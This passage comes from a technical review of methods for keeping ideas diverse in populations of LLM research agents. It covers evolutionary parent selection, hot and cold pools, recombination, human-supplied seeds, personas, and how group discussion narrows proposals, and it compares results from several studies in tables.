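Drawing earlier ideas uniformly at random also eliminates lineages by chance, until only one is left. In a population of 100, this takes about 200 generations on average.

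In real systems, a new idea can be more or less fit than its parents, so it can overtake the leading lineage. But real systems can also select more harshly. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) describes a search that draws parents only from the top 20% of ideas, in proportion to fitness, so the other 80% can't become parents in that round.

Lange and colleagues' second rule partly protects against a takeover by dividing a program's weight by one plus its number of children, so a program with nine children gets a tenth of its original weight. This stops the system from using one parent over and over, but the parent's lineage can still spread because each new child starts with no children. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), the model sees the parent and two other solutions from the archive, which are never the parent's ancestors.

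### Islands, hot pools and cold pools

Dividing a population into islands should limit a takeover by one strong lineage, because the lineage can't spread to another island until one of its members migrates. In ShinkaEvolve, all islands start from the same program and occasionally exchange members, but the best program on each island can't migrate.

Too much migration defeats the purpose. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, compared four arrangements on the circle-packing problem described earlier, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1,000 programs each:

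| Arrangement | Best sum of radii | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two islands with frequent migration | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two isolated populations | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

The two islands became nearly identical and ended up less diverse than a single population.

EvoDiverse is the system that the paper proposes. It has a cold pool, which strongly favors good ideas, and a hot pool, which is more tolerant. Each pool selects an idea x with a probability that depends on its cost h(x), where a lower cost is better:

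p(x) ∝ exp(−β × h(x))

The cold pool has a larger β. After n rounds of selection alone, the weight of an idea becomes exp(−nβ × h(x)), so halving β doubles the time a lineage needs to spread. In the earlier table, for example, the weaker preference reaches 24% after ten generations instead of five.

Simply copying ideas between the pools would cause problems. Good ideas from the cold pool would take over the hot one, and the cold pool would immediately discard most of what came back. EvoDiverse instead picks one idea from each pool and swaps them with this probability:

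min(1, exp(−ξ × (β_cold − β_hot) × (h_hot − h_cold)))

The swap always happens if the hot pool's idea is better, often happens if it is slightly worse, and almost never happens if it is much worse. The system adjusts ξ during the run to keep the share of accepted swaps at roughly 30% to 50%.

In the circle-packing results, separating the populations raises diversity from 0.61 to 0.76, which is most of the gain. The complete EvoDiverse system adds only 0.02 more, but its best score is much better. The diversity score is based on the words in the code, so differences in wording may inflate it. All four arrangements fell short of the 2.636 that ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve reached.

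EvoDiverse produced more diverse results than the methods it was compared with on two other tasks. In a search for molecules that might block a disease-related protein, it ended with about 90 diverse candidates, compared with about 50 for a standard evolutionary search. In a search for equations that fit scientific data, its programs were further apart than those from isolated populations in all four fields, though only by 0.008 to 0.035.

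The molecule experiments also tested raising the model's sampling temperature in a single population. The average score of the ten best candidates fell from 0.66 to 0.59 for one protein and from 0.82 to 0.70 for the other. Making the model more random was therefore a poor substitute for adding a second, more tolerant pool. None of these experiments tested choosing parents uniformly at random.

### Random parents and a biased merge

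Uniform draws prevent selection from favoring one lineage, but the merge can still favor one theme. Suppose 1% of the ideas involve self-training, the method that the undirected Claude agents kept choosing. Parents are drawn uniformly, but the model keeps self-training in the child whenever either parent has it. The share of ideas with self-training then grows like this:

share after n generations = 1 − 0.99^(2^n)

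It reaches 28% after five generations, 72% after seven and nearly 100% after ten, even faster than the lineage with twice the fitness. No model is this consistent, but a weaker bias would have the same effect more slowly.

Asking a model to merge earlier ideas also encourages it to connect two bodies of work, a type of idea that Chen and colleagues found models already produce too often. Recombination could therefore widen the range of topics while making the types of ideas more similar. Using several models for the merges, as in the Core War experiment, would at least vary the bias.

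Some merges combine only the vocabulary of the two parent ideas. *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026), a benchmark for proposals that build on earlier research, penalizes such cosmetic recombination and rewards proposals that substantially change the ideas they inherit.

### Pairing a scientist's paper with a highly cited one

Recombination can start from human work instead of an archive of model ideas, so that the variation comes from outside the population. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) built a generator that does this for *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, a study of how scientists rate ideas. They recruited researchers from six departments at Duke University, ranging from biomedical engineering to sociology.

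Each idea came from two papers. One was a recent paper by the scientist who would rate the ideas or, for most junior participants, by their advisor. The other was a highly cited paper meant as inspiration. The generator sampled 50 pairs with an inspiring paper from a different department and 50 with one from the same department. GPT-4o used summaries of both papers to look for patterns in the inspiring paper that it could apply to the scientist's subject.

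The pairing was only partly random, because many combinations of departments don't work well. For each combination, the researchers first paired one paper from the scientist's side with ten possible inspirations and generated five ideas from each pair. They used the average score that a model gave these 50 ideas to measure how compatible the two departments were.

A model then scored all 100 ideas for each scientist, and the scientist rated the top three from each type of pair. Filtering this heavily is reasonable if most pairs fail. If only one pair in 20 leads to a good idea, the chance of getting no good ideas is 36% with 20 random pairs and less than 1% with 100.

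Recombining ideas at random helps only if the filter can recognize the good ones. *SciDER* (2026), which presents an automated research system, describes model judges as so noisy that picking ideas from a small pool is effectively random. To avoid bad combinations from the start, *EvoSci* (2026) tells its agents not to combine fields unless the method fits the problem.

The scientists' ratings don't show whether cross-department pairs gave better ideas, because Zhang, Wang and Chen didn't report the two types separately. The design would suit that comparison, since every scientist rated three ideas of each type in each of two rounds, but it would compare only the best few of each type, not typical pairs.

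The scientists rated the generated ideas well below an idea from a published human paper. This was a demanding comparison, because the human papers had already passed review and attracted citations.

The paper's main finding was that scientists rated the same human idea 0.61 points higher on a ten-point scale in the second round, typically a few weeks after the first. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. In other tests of recombination, raters should see ideas from different generations together. Otherwise, a population's later ideas could appear better than its earlier ones because the raters have become more generous.

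### Distant patents and explicit comparison

*FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines merging with a search through 16,050 recent US patents. The system links patents that cite each other, share technical features or have similar embeddings. It follows these links, writing ideas as it goes, and searches more often near patents that led to good ideas. The resulting ideas form the first population.

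A model then merges the main technical features of two ideas at a time. The published algorithm doesn't specify how the system chooses the two. Some of the merged ideas also go through a step called isolation island, in which the system samples patents from a part of the network with no links to the current patents and asks the model to work them in. Despite its name, this step doesn't create a separate population.

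The system chooses which ideas survive by pooling parents and children, drawing a random group from the pool, and keeping the group's highest-scoring idea. It repeats this until the next population is full. An average idea can survive if the rest of its group is worse, so this selection is less strict than keeping only the top scorers.

FlowPIE's ideas were more diverse than those of the other systems tested, and removing the isolation-island step reduced their diversity. The average score for novelty and feasibility was 0.68 for the first population, 0.73 after evolution without distant patents, and 0.76 with them. We would expect this score to rise because the system selects ideas by the same criteria. Human experts gave FlowPIE a smaller lead, scoring it 0.39 compared with 0.34 for the best alternative.

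The test without distant patents shows that randomly sampled outside material helped. Both versions chose their parents in the same way, so the test doesn't show whether choosing parents at random helped.

*IDEAgent* (2026) develops ideas in lineages, repairing and refining them. It relies on comparison for diversity, checking new ideas against finished ideas, their ancestors and rejected proposals. Its measure, Yield, is the size of the largest set of ideas that are all good enough and all different from each other. If six of ten ideas pass the quality threshold but four of those six are near-duplicates of each other, the Yield is 3.

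Across 32 computer-science topics, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best alternative. IDEAgent also produced at least one acceptable idea on eight times as many topics, so the alternative succeeded on at most four of the 32. The Yield ratio is therefore large partly because the alternative rarely produced an acceptable idea. The comparison covers the whole system, including the repairs, so it doesn't measure the effect of recombination alone.

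### Random and chosen partners compared

*EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of random recombination on research ideas. The system starts from a language-processing paper and ten of its references. GPT-4o-mini writes a population of ideas, and in each of three rounds it revises every idea using new literature and then merges pairs of ideas.

The system revises each idea using papers chosen by the idea's rank. The top 40% of ideas get closely related papers, the next 40% get papers on neighboring topics, and the bottom 20% get papers from distant fields. To merge ideas, the system groups similar ones into 30 clusters, takes the best idea from each cluster, and pairs it with the most distant idea still available.

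One variant replaced this with random pairs. Others left out merging, the rank-based revision or both:

| Version | Novelty | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distant partner | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Random partner | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| No merging | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Most distant partner, same revision for all | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| No merging, same revision for all | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

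Novelty is the share of ideas whose similarity to every reference paper is below 0.4. Diversity is the share whose similarity to every other idea is below 0.8, so it mainly detects near-duplicates. Merging random partners raised novelty considerably but increased diversity by only 0.01. Choosing distant partners increased diversity by another 0.03.

That last difference is small enough to be noise. In a separate test of how many parents to use, what appears to be the full system's usual setting scored 0.38 for novelty instead of 0.40, and the researchers didn't measure variation between runs. The quality scores are also doubtful. An idea is supposed to count as high-quality if it wins all five rounds of a tournament that matches ideas with similar records, but only about 3% of ideas should do that.

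The random variant wasn't fully random either, because it chose parents through tournaments that favor high scores and then paired them at random. It also didn't use the clusters, so the comparison changed both which ideas became parents and how they were paired. Lange and colleagues report that their weighted rule beat random search and greedy selection on programs, but their best-of-N baseline starts from the initial program every time, so it doesn't test uniform draws from an archive. None of these experiments made a direct comparison for research ideas, which would change only how the system draws parents and keep the merging prompt, literature and budget fixed.

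The parent-count test hints at what a uniform draw might do. Novelty was 0.38 with 20 or 30 parents per round but fell to 0.31 with 40, while diversity fell slightly from 0.58 to 0.54. Li and colleagues suspect that a larger group brings in redundant or weakly related ideas, and a uniform draw would include even more of these.

Most of the novelty seems to come from the literature. When every idea got the same kind of revision, merging ideas raised novelty only from 0.05 to 0.06. When different ideas got different literature, merging raised it from 0.25 to 0.40. An operator using recombination should therefore vary the literature used for the parent ideas before trying to improve how they are paired.

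## Starting agents from human-chosen problems

Recombination draws mostly on a population's own ideas. An operator can instead ask people for a problem, a hunch or a broad direction to start from. An agent then works out a solution and tests it.

Starting agents from human-chosen problems is the clearest case of outside variation, because people both supply the content of each seed and choose it. When an agent starts from a set of papers, the model still chooses which problem to take from them. In the comparisons described earlier, Tang and Yang's agents often added a new method to their starting papers but rarely a new question, and Zhong and colleagues' agents fell further behind people in tasks than in methods. Agents therefore seem to need more help with problems than with methods.

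### New solutions to students' problems

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* treats a product idea as a match between a need and a solution. For example, one student noticed that people like to wear high heels on special occasions but can't walk far in them, and proposed a shoe with a heel that folds down. A model could keep that need and propose a different solution, such as flat shoes that roll up to fit in a handbag.

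The researchers tried this with 100 student ideas. For each one, GPT-4o proposed ten products that solved the same problem in a different way, and the researchers picked one at random. The students' problems kept the pool spread out, and the random draw kept it from containing only GPT-4o's first answer to each problem.

The resulting ideas had a diversity of 0.739, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4o unaided and 0.773 for the students. Starting from human problems therefore closed about 64% of the gap between GPT-4o and the students. Random personas did at least as well, scoring 0.757, even though there were only 20 of them and they required no work from students.

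The score measures how far apart the ideas are, not whether they address needs that the model would otherwise miss, so this result doesn't show that personas can replace people. Some student ideas were hard for GPT-4o to reach. When the researchers increased a pool of its ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the hardest student idea to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Starting from students' problems might bring a model closer to such ideas, but the experiment didn't measure this separately.

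The students chose their problems while writing complete ideas for a class, and the researchers later reused the problems. People who know that a model will supply the solution might choose harder or stranger problems.

### Starting directions for a team of Claude agents

The nine Claude agents in the project by Wen and colleagues started from different directions. According to Anthropic, one agent's prompt recommended interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's recommended giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents then chose their own ideas and experiments.

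Their task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods, while the nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

A second team of nine, the undirected agents described earlier, made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

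This is direct evidence from real research agents, but each condition had only one team, so chance could explain some of the difference. Wen and colleagues also don't say who wrote the directions. The result supports giving agents different starting points, but it doesn't show that people are the best source of them.

### Complete research ideas from people

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested human ideas directly. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in teams of five. Each team tried to train one kind of misbehavior, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), out of a small open-weight model. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes, and post the score on a shared team leaderboard.

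The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year. Each idea was a written description of a training method, and its author could spend up to eight hours on it. The researchers compared 30 runs that started from these ideas with 30 that didn't. In the prompt, they told agents to implement the human idea faithfully and then improve it, but allowed them to switch if another approach clearly did better after a fair trial. Runs with and without human ideas reached similar scores.

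In those runs, every agent in a team started from the same idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether giving the agents different ideas would help them make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of it. They ran seven teams without human ideas, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. A model sorted the proposed methods into eight families.

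The teams with five different ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 effective families, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for the teams with a shared idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team had fallen to about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families. Their scores were similar throughout, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

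The shared leaderboard probably contributed to this convergence, since agents could see which method was winning and copy it. Some methods were also more prominent in the literature. In the main runs, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a well-known paper.

Many of the human ideas were also weak starting points, because their authors had no chance to test and revise them. For three of the seven kinds of misbehavior covered, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

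The experiment is therefore good evidence that these human ideas didn't help these agents, but it doesn't show that agents can do without people. All the agents, including those without a human idea, read a survey of published research before they started. People had also chosen the problem and the tests that measured success. The human ideas supplied methods, but agents seem to need more help choosing problems. The result could be different if people chose different problems for different agents.

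A starting point may have a more lasting effect when agents work separately. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) found that independent runs of one agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that much more compute didn't close the gaps. Each run tended to stay in one region of the possible solutions, or "idea basin". Cai and colleagues didn't test human seeds, but a seed that put an agent in a different basin could affect the whole run, and a bad seed could trap the agent.

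### How specific a seed should be

A person could seed an agent with a broad hint, a well-defined problem or a full plan. In terms of the entropy formula from the beginning, a more specific seed usually makes agents with different seeds differ more and agents with the same seed differ less. A hint leaves more of the choice to the model's prior. If the hint is so broad that the model's most likely idea still fits, it may add no variation.

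Wen and colleagues found during development that vague directions worked much better than specific ideas written in advance. One reason was the skew in the ideas described earlier. The other was that many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work. Agents committed to these ideas wasted compute on them after early bad results, when they would otherwise have tried something else. Claude wrote the specific ideas, so the comparison doesn't show how well specific ideas from people would have worked.

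The full plans in the later study came from people, and they neither helped nor hurt noticeably. Agents were allowed to abandon a plan, which may have prevented the waste that Wen and colleagues saw. If so, an operator could give agents detailed seeds as long as the agents can abandon them when early results are bad.

Giving agents a fixed workflow seems to hurt their results. Wen and colleagues tried a set sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to running the full training, and it did worse than no prescribed workflow. Without one, agents ran experiments that needed little compute to check an idea's main assumption before running a full test. This finding also comes from development runs, which the researchers didn't validate at full scale.

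Giving agents a well-defined problem and letting them choose the method seems the most promising compromise. For instance, a person might notice that a model expresses uncertainty in English but sounds confident when it makes the same guess in Finnish. That observation gives the agent a specific question without committing it to a particular explanation or training method. The student experiment used seeds of this kind, but nobody has compared hints, problems and plans written by the same people and given to the same research agents.

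### How many different seeds people can supply

Human seeds are expensive compared with agents' time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid their researchers $150 an hour, while running the model behind an agent cost about $4 an hour. An idea that took a researcher eight hours therefore cost $1,200, as much as 300 agent-hours, excluding experiment hardware. Short problem statements should cost much less than complete methods, which is another reason to ask people for problems.

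As with assigned directions, the number of seeds limits how much variation they can add. The researchers collected seven ideas for resisting jailbreaks, so the choice of idea could add at most 2.8 bits (log₂ 7).

People also favor some problems over others. The researchers in this study could choose among ten kinds of misbehavior, but none of their 30 ideas addressed three of them. Random assignment would have left out fewer than one on average. Some of this clustering may reflect who was available, since each person worked on the problem they felt most confident about.

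The human methods did not seem especially unusual either. Model judges gave the human ideas for sycophancy a novelty score of 36 out of 100, compared with 39 for the agents' winning method. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. The judges may have missed kinds of novelty that an expert would notice, but the similarity is plausible because the people and the agents drew on much the same literature.

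An operator should therefore count how many distinct problems people supplied, not just how many people took part. Asking a few specialists for longer lists may not help much. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* cites earlier research in which people also fell back on familiar approaches, and repeated practice at creative tasks made their ideas less novel. People from different fields are more likely to bring different problems, although some of those problems may be harder for the agents to test.

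### Using a model to draw out human ideas

A model could help people produce more seeds, but if it does too much of the work, its own prior will shape them. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested this with 486 participants, who each had to find a new use for car parts such as cameras or speakers. Some worked alone and some could chat freely with GPT-4.1. The rest wrote an initial idea before the model helped in one of three ways:

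- In question mode, it offered facts and analogies to help participants find alternatives, then asked questions about the one they chose.
- In suggestion mode, it proposed alternative ideas and then ways to develop them.
- In model-led mode, it rewrote the participant's idea.

Diversity in this table is the average distance between an idea's embedding and the average embedding of the other ideas in its group. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated quality.

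| Kind of help | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 |
| Free chat | 0.378 | 2.70 |
| None | 0.343 | 2.68 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 |

Ideas from question mode were 0.76 standard deviations more diverse than rewritten ideas, a fairly large effect. They were no more diverse than ideas from free chat, but they were higher in quality. Rewriting produced the ideas with the highest quality and lowest diversity.

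The researchers also compared each person's initial and final ideas. The diversity score rose by 0.07 with questions, and fell by 0.03 with suggestions and 0.09 with rewriting. These changes are harder to interpret because the researchers measured both versions against the average of the initial ideas, so the score would also have risen if the questions had pushed everyone in the same direction.

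A sample of the conversations suggests why questions helped. In model-led mode, 90% of participants accepted the rewritten idea without adding anything, while everyone in question mode developed their ideas substantially. One person who had proposed using car cameras for video calls learned from the model that the cameras could see in the dark, and turned the idea into a security system.

Some of the difference may come from wording. The model-led group's initial ideas were limited to ten words, so GPT-4.1 wrote most of the final text. Its uniform style may have made the ideas look more alike. In a second experiment, 640 participants invented products for students, with a 15-word limit for everyone. The advantage of questions over rewriting fell to 0.39 standard deviations.

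The second experiment also reversed the result for suggestions. Ideas from suggestion mode were 1.04 standard deviations more diverse than rewritten ideas, a larger advantage than questions had. Free chat also gave more diverse ideas than questions did. Maier and colleagues think suggestions may work better for products because people have to find a real need themselves and can use the suggestions as inspiration. So suggestions can narrow people's ideas but don't always.

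Rewriting in one step gave the least diverse ideas in both experiments, so an operator collecting seeds should avoid it. People could write down their problems before seeing any model output, then answer questions from the model about what makes each problem hard or what evidence would settle it. The agents can do the rewriting later, once each has its own problem.

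## Techniques compared in the same experiment

The techniques described so far were tested with different tasks, models and measures, so their scores don't show which one works best. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* allows a fairer comparison because it tested several techniques on the same task (inventing products for college students that would sell for under $50), with the same model (the August 2024 version of GPT-4o) and the same measure (mean pairwise distance).

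For the plain prompt, GPT-4o wrote 20 batches of 100 ideas, ten ideas at a time and with its earlier ideas in view. The researchers then drew 100 of the 2,000 ideas at random and measured their diversity. The other conditions changed this procedure:

- For random personas, constraints and sonnets, each of 20 sessions got a student persona, a requirement for the product, or a Shakespeare sonnet.
- For human-picked problems, GPT-4o proposed new solutions to the problems behind 100 student ideas.
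- For draft-and-revise, it listed ten ideas, made them bolder and more different from one another, and then described them in full.
- For repeated refinement, it took 100 ideas and made each one bolder, twice.
- For independent sessions, it wrote only one idea per session.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity | Change from plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.773 | +0.094 |
| Random personas | 0.757 | +0.078 |
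| Human-picked problems | 0.739 | +0.060 |
| Random constraints | 0.735 | +0.056 |
| Draft-and-revise | 0.698 | +0.019 |
| Random sonnets | 0.686 | +0.007 |
| Plain prompt | 0.679 | 0 |
| Repeated refinement | 0.575 | −0.104 |
| Independent sessions | 0.452 | −0.227 |

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.009, so human-picked problems and random constraints are effectively tied, as are the sonnets and the plain prompt. For comparison, a pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763 on the same task.

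These intervals don't account for the choice of seeds, which can matter more than the choice of technique. Across the milder and more eccentric lists described earlier, diversity ranged from about 0.69 to 0.75 for personas and from about 0.70 to 0.76 for constraints. The worst list of either kind did no better than draft-and-revise, so an operator who chooses personas based on the table could easily pick a list that hardly helps.

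### Sonnets and repeated refinement

The sonnets were a test of whether any random text would help. Each one came before the usual instructions, and the model was not told to use it. With 20 sessions, the choice of persona, constraint or sonnet could add at most 4.3 bits of variation (log₂ 20). Personas closed 83% of the gap between the plain prompt and humans, constraints closed 60%, and sonnets closed 7%.

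This is probably because a persona or constraint changes which products make sense, while a sonnet about aging doesn't. In terms of the entropy formula, the seeds varied but the mutual information between seed and idea stayed close to zero. The sonnets might have done better if the prompt had asked for a product based on an image in the poem, but the researchers didn't test this.

Repeated refinement did worse than the plain prompt because it added the same features, especially scents, to many of the ideas. A lamp, a pillow and a water bottle become more alike if all three are scented. The instruction was the same for every idea, so the model could make each one bolder in the same way.

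Draft-and-revise also asked for bolder ideas, but it slightly raised diversity. Unlike the other procedure, it showed the model ten ideas together and required it to make them different from one another. This suggests that comparing ideas helps more than asking for boldness, although the two procedures differed in other ways too.

Research agents have their own stock features. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash populations that Zhong and colleagues ran on automated research, building a benchmark accounted for 27% of method labels when agents had no assigned topic, compared with 7% for human papers. Telling every agent to make its proposal more ambitious could produce many more benchmarks.

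### Independent sessions

The lowest diversity score in the product experiment, 0.452, came from generating each idea in a fresh session, without access to the ideas from other sessions. Even o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organizers, scored higher, at 0.495. The lowest score is the most important one for agent populations because many of them work this way, with each agent starting in a fresh session and proposing one idea without seeing what the other copies have proposed.

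Isolation alone probably doesn't explain the result. If the 20 batches under the plain prompt were generated in separate sessions, as they were for personas, the model couldn't see ideas from other batches there either. Only about 5% of randomly drawn pairs would then come from the same batch, since each idea shares its batch with 99 of the other 1,999. Yet the ideas were still 0.679 apart on average.

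The difference was that each batch had to contain 100 ideas, so the model had to go beyond the ideas it produces most often. If every session worked through the same ranked list of products, a hundred one-idea sessions would all return the top product, while a random draw from longer sessions would include products from the whole list.

An operator could use this effect without seeds by having each agent list many ideas and then choosing one at random for it to pursue. How well this works depends on how long a list the model can write. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models for ideas on 155 open scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model could see its earlier answers and continued until an answer was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one.

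GPT-4o gave about 10 ideas per question on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about 18, or 31 to 35 with reasoning turned on. These are old models, and newer ones may keep producing ideas for longer, but based on these results, a list of 100 research ideas could contain many repeats.

The other remedy is to give each session a different seed. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one research direction for each of 24 researchers, using information about that researcher as the seed. The suggestions covered 22 distinct directions, with two pairs of near-duplicates. The pilot was small and had no condition without seeds, so it doesn't show how much of the variety came from them.

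### More samples or more kinds of seed

Since generating ideas takes little effort, an operator might prefer to generate more of them instead of using these techniques. The product researchers tested this by enlarging a pool of GPT-4o ideas and measuring how close it came to the 200 student ideas.

| Distance to the nearest GPT-4o idea | Pool of 100 | Pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average student idea | 0.546 | 0.478 |
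| Hardest student idea to match | 0.762 | 0.711 |

Coverage was still improving at 1,000 ideas, and the researchers describe it as approaching the human level. But they don't report the average distance from a student idea to the nearest other student idea, which they would need to support that description.

The student ideas' spanning-tree score, which is the average length of the links in the tree that joins them, is 0.481. The average distance from a student idea to its nearest neighbor can't be longer than this, because every link from an idea is at least as long as the distance to its nearest neighbor. By this rough estimate, a pool of no more than 200 student ideas covers the students' range about as well as 1,000 GPT-4o ideas do, and possibly better.

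Each extra idea also helps less as the pool grows. Going from 100 to 1,000 ideas lowered the average distance by 0.068. If every tenfold increase has the same effect, lowering it by another 0.068 will take 9,000 more ideas instead of 900.

Drawing more samples works well for directions that the model already proposes fairly often, but seeds can help much more with rare ones. Suppose the model proposes some direction once in 10,000 attempts. A thousand unseeded agents have about a 10% chance of proposing it at least once. If the operator instead divides the same thousand agents equally among 20 seeds, and one seed raises the probability to 5% per attempt, the 50 agents with that seed have a 92% chance of proposing it at least once.

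An operator doesn't know in advance which seed will have this effect. That is a reason to use several kinds of seed instead of a longer list of one kind. The product experiment supports this only indirectly, because the researchers didn't compare how well seeded and unseeded pools covered the student ideas.

Some direct evidence comes from research ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an earlier study in which only about 200 of 4,000 generated research ideas were unique. When Zhong and colleagues tested enlarged populations, matches with human ideas generally rose faster with assigned topics than without, but levelled off far below the human level either way.

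Extra samples also take longer to evaluate in research. Someone can skim a thousand product ideas in a day, but testing a thousand research proposals could take years of computing time.

### How far the ranking carries over

The task favored the personas because they were all students and the products were for students. A persona's needs are less likely to suggest good research questions than good product ideas.

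The choice of model is a smaller concern, at least for how the techniques rank. Deng and colleagues also found that ordinary personas did better than draft-and-revise on fitness products, and that draft-and-revise did better than the plain prompt. The ranking was the same for GPT-4o and two 2026 models. Their measure counted combinations of categories instead of using embeddings.

The size of the effects was less consistent. On GPT-4o, draft-and-revise closed 61% of the gap to humans in the fitness experiment and 20% in the student-product experiment. This may be because the baselines differed. Deng and colleagues' plain prompt produced one idea at a time, while the student-product prompt asked for ten, so it may already have had some of the benefit of drafting ideas together.

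Newer models can also change how much a technique helps. Wang and colleagues found a gain from giving agents different papers, but on average it mostly disappeared between the 2025 models they tested and their 2026 successors. A ranking based on a 2024 model is still a reasonable guide to what to try first, but operators should rerun the comparison on the model they plan to use.

Changes in vocabulary may also have inflated the scores for personas. The researchers checked for effects of wording only in their earlier comparison of students and GPT-4, not in this ranking. They also did not measure whether any of these techniques affected the quality of the ideas.

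### A comparison on research ideas

Zhong and colleagues come closest to such a ranking for research ideas. They compared four ways of informing agents, with each population writing 300 proposals. In one condition, agents had only a description of their research area. In another, every agent also got the same map of the field, which listed the 100 most common tasks, methods and task–method pairs in 2025 papers and the frequency of each.

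In a third condition, each agent had an assigned topic, such as drug discovery or multi-agent systems. The topics came from labels on published papers, and the 300 agents working on automated research had 177 different topics among them. The last condition added access to other agents' work. After 150 agents with assigned topics had finished, another 150 could search their proposals and research notes.

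To score diversity, a language model compared each proposal with the most similar ones in its population. It checked separately whether they had the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. A proposal's score is the weighted share of these five parts that matched none of the compared proposals. Parts that rarely match among human papers count for more. The score depends less on wording than embedding distance does, but the model agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 70% of motivations and 87.5% of approaches.

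These are the scores for automated research, where the human papers scored 87.5%:

| What agents had | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area description | 12.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Map of the field | 9.9% | 22.5% | 22.3% |
| Assigned topic | 62.2% | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| Assigned topic and earlier proposals | 63.3% | 73.6% | 63.8% |

Topics increased diversity by far the most, by more than 30 points. Chance can't explain an increase that large, since diversity changed by at most 2.2 points in repeat runs of some conditions. The human score is, if anything, too low for this comparison, because it covers 1,136 papers and a larger set gives each paper more chances to match another.

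The map of the field contained far more information than a topic but barely changed diversity. It showed which directions were crowded, and agents were prompted to treat it as a reference rather than a menu. But every agent got the same map, so it gave them no reason to choose differently from one another. This fits the other evidence that seeds have to differ between agents.

Access to earlier proposals helped DeepSeek considerably and the other two models only a little. With K2 Horizon, another model in the experiment, diversity was 80.3% when agents received only topics and 78.0% when they also saw earlier proposals. Letting agents see one another's work therefore isn't a reliable substitute for giving them different starting points.

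Higher diversity also did not bring the proposals much closer to the research that people went on to do. The researchers used the same five parts to measure how much of the content of the 2026 human papers appeared in at least one proposal. For DeepSeek, this share was 1.7% with only the area description, 2.1% with topics, and 1.8% with topics and earlier proposals. Human papers scored 10.5% when compared with one another.

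The agents given topics and earlier proposals worked on 192 tasks, nearly as many as the 200 in the human papers. But they seldom used the same approaches as the papers, even on the same problem. Assigned topics spread agents across a field, but the shared model still largely determined what they did within each topic.

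## Whether added breadth survives discussion and selection, and improves results

An operator can lose the benefit of different seeds at several points after the agents propose ideas. Agents may merge their ideas during discussion, someone has to choose which ones to test, and the unusual ones may not work.

### What discussion does to differences

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics. In each session, a small group, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, talked for several rounds and then wrote one proposal. Each kind of group held 50 separate sessions per topic, producing 1,000 proposals in total.

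The researchers measured diversity with the Vendi score, which uses the similarity of the proposals' embeddings to calculate an effective number of different proposals. The score matched the majority view of five PhD students in 87% of comparisons. A model rated a sample of the proposals out of 10.

| Group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
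| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The experts from different fields wrote the least varied proposals, although such groups are usually brought together for variety. In neuroscience, their proposal titles repeatedly combined multi-scale modeling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use. The student groups covered memory replay in the hippocampus, alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks, and several other subjects.

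The paper attributes this to authority, and the transcripts give that explanation some support. Collaborators opened with deferential phrases in about 61% of the sessions with a leader and with disagreement in fewer than 1%. Their messages were also more similar to the leader's opening message (0.63) than students' messages were to the first speaker's (0.44).

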